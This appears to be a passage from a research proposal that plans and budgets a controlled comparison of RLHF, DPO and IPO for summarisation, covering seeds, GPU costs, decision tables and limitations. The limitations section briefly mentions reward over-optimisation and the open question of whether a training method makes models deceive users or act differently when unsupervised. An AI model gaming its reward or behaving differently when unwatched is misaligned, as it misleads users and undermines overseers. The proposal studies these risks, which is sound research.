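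**Tuning.** The group runs 12 trials of each trained arm in each condition, drawing the regularisation strength and learning rate at random. The ranges in common use are too narrow. *ξ-DPO* (2026) lists 0.01 to 0.1 for DPO's β and 0.01 to 1 for IPO's τ, but the best β in the studies above ranged from about 0.003 to 10. The group therefore searches that whole range for DPO and a quarter of those values, about 0.00075 to 2.5, for IPO, so the two searches are equally wide. It then picks the setting with the highest true reward at a KL of 6 on separate validation prompts.

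The proposal sets the **smallest difference that matters** at 0.25 standard deviations of the true reward among SFT responses. If rewards are roughly normally distributed, a policy whose average reward is higher by that much wins about 57% of comparisons with an otherwise similar one.

**Seeds.** Three comparisons are planned: RLHF against offline DPO, RLHF against online DPO, and offline DPO against offline IPO. The best available guide to the noise is Ackermann and colleagues' spread between seeds, a standard deviation of 2.7 points of win rate for PPO and 0.7 for DPO. Taking 2.7 for every method and correcting for three comparisons gives

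seeds per method = 20.9 × (2.7/7)² = 3.1

which rounds up to four. One more for the small sample makes five. Testing whether a gap changes with model size doubles the requirement to 6.2, so the fuller version uses eight. These numbers rest on three runs per method, and the pilot should replace them.

Each seed has its own labels, reward model and data order, which all the methods share where they apply. The group can then pair results by seed, as *FSPO* does with three seeds. There is good reason to use more than three, because the 95% interval for the average paired difference extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side with three seeds but only 1.2 with five.

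### Runs and cost

Ackermann and colleagues report running times for a 1-billion-parameter model on eight A100 processors. Training the reward model took 42 minutes (5.6 GPU-hours), and PPO took 169 minutes (22.5 GPU-hours) per 100,000 responses. The experiments in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* needed a similar amount of compute with a model of the same size, about 20 GPU-hours for 75,000 episodes, or about 27 per 100,000.

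Adding 2.5 GPU-hours to grade each run's checkpoints gives these estimates:

| Run at 1 billion parameters | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Reward model | 6 |
| Offline DPO or IPO, three passes | 10 |
| RL on the learned reward, online DPO or online IPO | 25 |
| RL on the true reward | 28 |

The offline figure is based on the assumption that three passes over 100,000 pairs take about as much compute as training the reward model on Ackermann and colleagues' 278,000 pairs, plus a third more for running the reference model. The extra 3 hours in the last row are for scoring with the 8-billion-parameter model.

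The small version runs every arm in the baseline with five seeds, and also runs offline DPO and IPO at the other two levels of agreement. The fuller version runs the baseline with eight seeds at 410 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, and the other six conditions with five seeds at 1 billion. It skips arms that a change can't affect. For example, it doesn't rerun offline DPO when the reward model is limited, because offline DPO doesn't use that model.

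| GPU-hours | Small version | Fuller version |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, data and best-of-54 samples | 100 | 420 |
| Tuning in the baseline | 1,476 | 6,199 |
| Final runs in the baseline | 645 | 4,334 |
| Other conditions, with their own tuning | 680 | 10,042 |
| **Total** | **2,901** | **20,995** |
| Policies trained | 170 | 853 |
| Cost at $3.99 per GPU-hour | $11,600 | $83,800 |
| Cost at $6.88 per GPU-hour | $20,000 | $144,400 |

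The fuller version's total assumes that cost rises in proportion to model size. The prices are October 2026 list prices for the H100 processor from the cloud providers Lambda ($3.99, in machines with eight processors) and AWS ($6.88, on demand). Both come from IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026). Counting an A100-hour as an H100-hour probably overstates the cost, because the H100 is newer and faster. But H100 rents have risen 35% since January, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Another rise of that size would increase the fuller version's cost to about $113,000.

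By comparison, Li's roughly 240 runs took 235 GPU-hours and cost about $705 at $3 per GPU-hour. Most of the difference comes from online training and tuning, which takes more than 60% of the budget in both versions of this test.

### What to cut first

If the fuller version has to be reduced, RL and the online arms at 60% and 100% agreement should be dropped first. The main question at those levels is whether IPO's finite target helps, which can be tested with the offline arms alone. This cut saves about 2,600 GPU-hours, or $10,500.

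The next cut is the 2.8-billion-parameter model, which accounts for 7,300 GPU-hours, or $29,000. Without it, the test can still detect a difference between two sizes but can't show a trend. Together, the two cuts reduce the cost to about $44,000.

If even the small version is too expensive, researchers can drop online IPO to save about 15%. They should keep online DPO, because without it the cause of any RLHF lead would be unclear. Reducing tuning or seeds only for the expensive methods would save more, but it would make the comparison unfair.

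Better engineering may save money without cutting any part of the test. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, sped up training by generating new responses while the policy trains on slightly older ones. If the test uses this method, all the online arms should have the same delay between generating responses and training on them.

### From results to conclusions

"Equal" in this table means that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within 0.25 standard deviations of zero.

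| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| RLHF beats offline DPO, but online DPO equals RLHF | Fresh, scored responses caused the lead, and reinforcement learning did not |
| RLHF beats both offline and online DPO | The RL loss or algorithm adds something beyond fresh data |
| RL on the true reward does no better than offline DPO | RL is poorly optimised, so a loss for RLHF says little about the method |
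| RL on the true reward is far ahead of RL on the learned one | Errors in the reward model limit RLHF |
| Best-of-54 beats RLHF at a KL of 3 | RL is not making full use of the reward model |
| IPO leads DPO only at 100% agreement | IPO's advantage is confined to one-sided labels |
| IPO leads by the same amount at every level of agreement | Something other than the finite target is responsible, perhaps the settings |
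| RLHF falls behind DPO only when the reward model is limited | The misspecification theory holds for this case |
| Offline methods fall behind only when the best responses are missing | Coverage explains the advantage of online training |
| The ranking changes when labels break the Bradley-Terry model | A result from Bradley-Terry labels alone does not carry over to other preferences |
| The ranking changes with model size | No general ranking is warranted |
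| RLHF, DPO and IPO are equal throughout | Choose the cheapest, which is offline DPO or IPO |

The first row needs some care because online DPO has two things that offline DPO lacks, fresh responses and a reward model to score them. The offline RL loss in the loss-by-data grid can separate their effects, since it trains on the fixed pairs with the reward model's scores. Running it would add about 170 GPU-hours to the small version, including tuning. If offline RL also equals RLHF, the benefit came from the reward model and the fresh responses were unnecessary.

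### Results that would refute each method's main claim

The argument for RLHF is that training a reward model and then running RL on it achieves higher true reward than direct training on the same labels. This claim fails if offline DPO matches RLHF in every condition while RL on the true reward clearly beats both. The result for RL on the true reward would show that the RL algorithm could have found a better policy with a better learned reward.

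The main claim for DPO is that it reaches the same optimum as RLHF without reinforcement learning. The baseline meets the conditions for this claim as closely as a real network can. If offline DPO still trails RLHF by more than 0.25 standard deviations in the baseline, and adding preference pairs does not close the gap, then the equivalence has no practical value, even though the algebra is correct.

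A bandit experiment can test, in minutes, the algebra behind Yang and colleagues' claim that DPO can miss RLHF's optimum. A key step in their proof is that widening the gap between the two responses beyond this optimum lowers DPO's loss. That step holds when all the labels for a pair agree, but not when they are split as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. The test would use a reference policy that strongly disfavours the better response and labels that favour that response 75% of the time. If DPO trained to convergence settles anywhere other than RLHF's optimum, Yang and colleagues are right.

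The main claim for IPO is that its finite target protects the policy when labels are one-sided. That claim fails if DPO performs as well as IPO at 100% label agreement, both at a fixed KL and at the end of training. Comparing saved checkpoints at the same KL gives DPO the benefit of early stopping, so an IPO lead that appears only at the end of training would mean that the finite target works as a substitute for early stopping. That would still be convenient for a developer who can't measure true reward during training.

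### What the test cannot show

The simulated labels follow a single scoring rule, with random disagreement added. Real people also disagree because they want different things, and some of their mistakes are systematic. A method that works well at 60% agreement in this test might do badly when users split into two groups with opposite preferences.

The true reward is also true only by definition, because it is itself a model trained on preferences. RL with direct access to it may find summaries that it scores too highly. Ackermann and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating their PPO experiment with GPT-4.1 Nano as labeller and judge. PPO still improved on SFT, beating the reference summaries in 57.0% of comparisons, compared with 30.1% for SFT. They did not run DPO in that version.

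The test also can't settle what happens in frontier models, because its models have at most 2.8 billion parameters. Even the largest comparison of over-optimisation in DPO and IPO stopped at 6.9 billion, which Rafailov and colleagues attributed to limited compute. A reward score for short summaries also doesn't measure long-term safety, such as whether a model trained with one method is more likely to deceive its users or to behave differently when it works unsupervised for days.

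### A follow-up with human labels

A follow-up could retrain models with RLHF, online DPO, and the better of offline DPO and offline IPO, using 10,000 pairs each labelled by three people. At the rate Dubois and colleagues paid in 2023, about $0.30 per judgement, the labels would cost about $9,000. The follow-up would start from the settings used in the controlled test and run a small new search to adjust them for the new labels.

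Other people would then compare the finished policies' summaries in pairs, without knowing which method produced each one. Detecting a 57% win rate with 80% power takes about 400 prompts per pair of methods, before allowing for ties or differences between seeds. Dividing the prompts among policies from five seeds keeps one lucky run from determining the result. With three judges per prompt, all three comparisons would cost about $1,100.

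The judges should see the original post and have time to check the summary against it, because RLHF raised approval without raising correctness when Wen and colleagues' evaluators had only a few minutes. The three labels on each training pair also provide an estimate of how often people agree on this task. That estimate indicates which level of agreement in the controlled test, 60%, 75% or 100%, is closest to practice.
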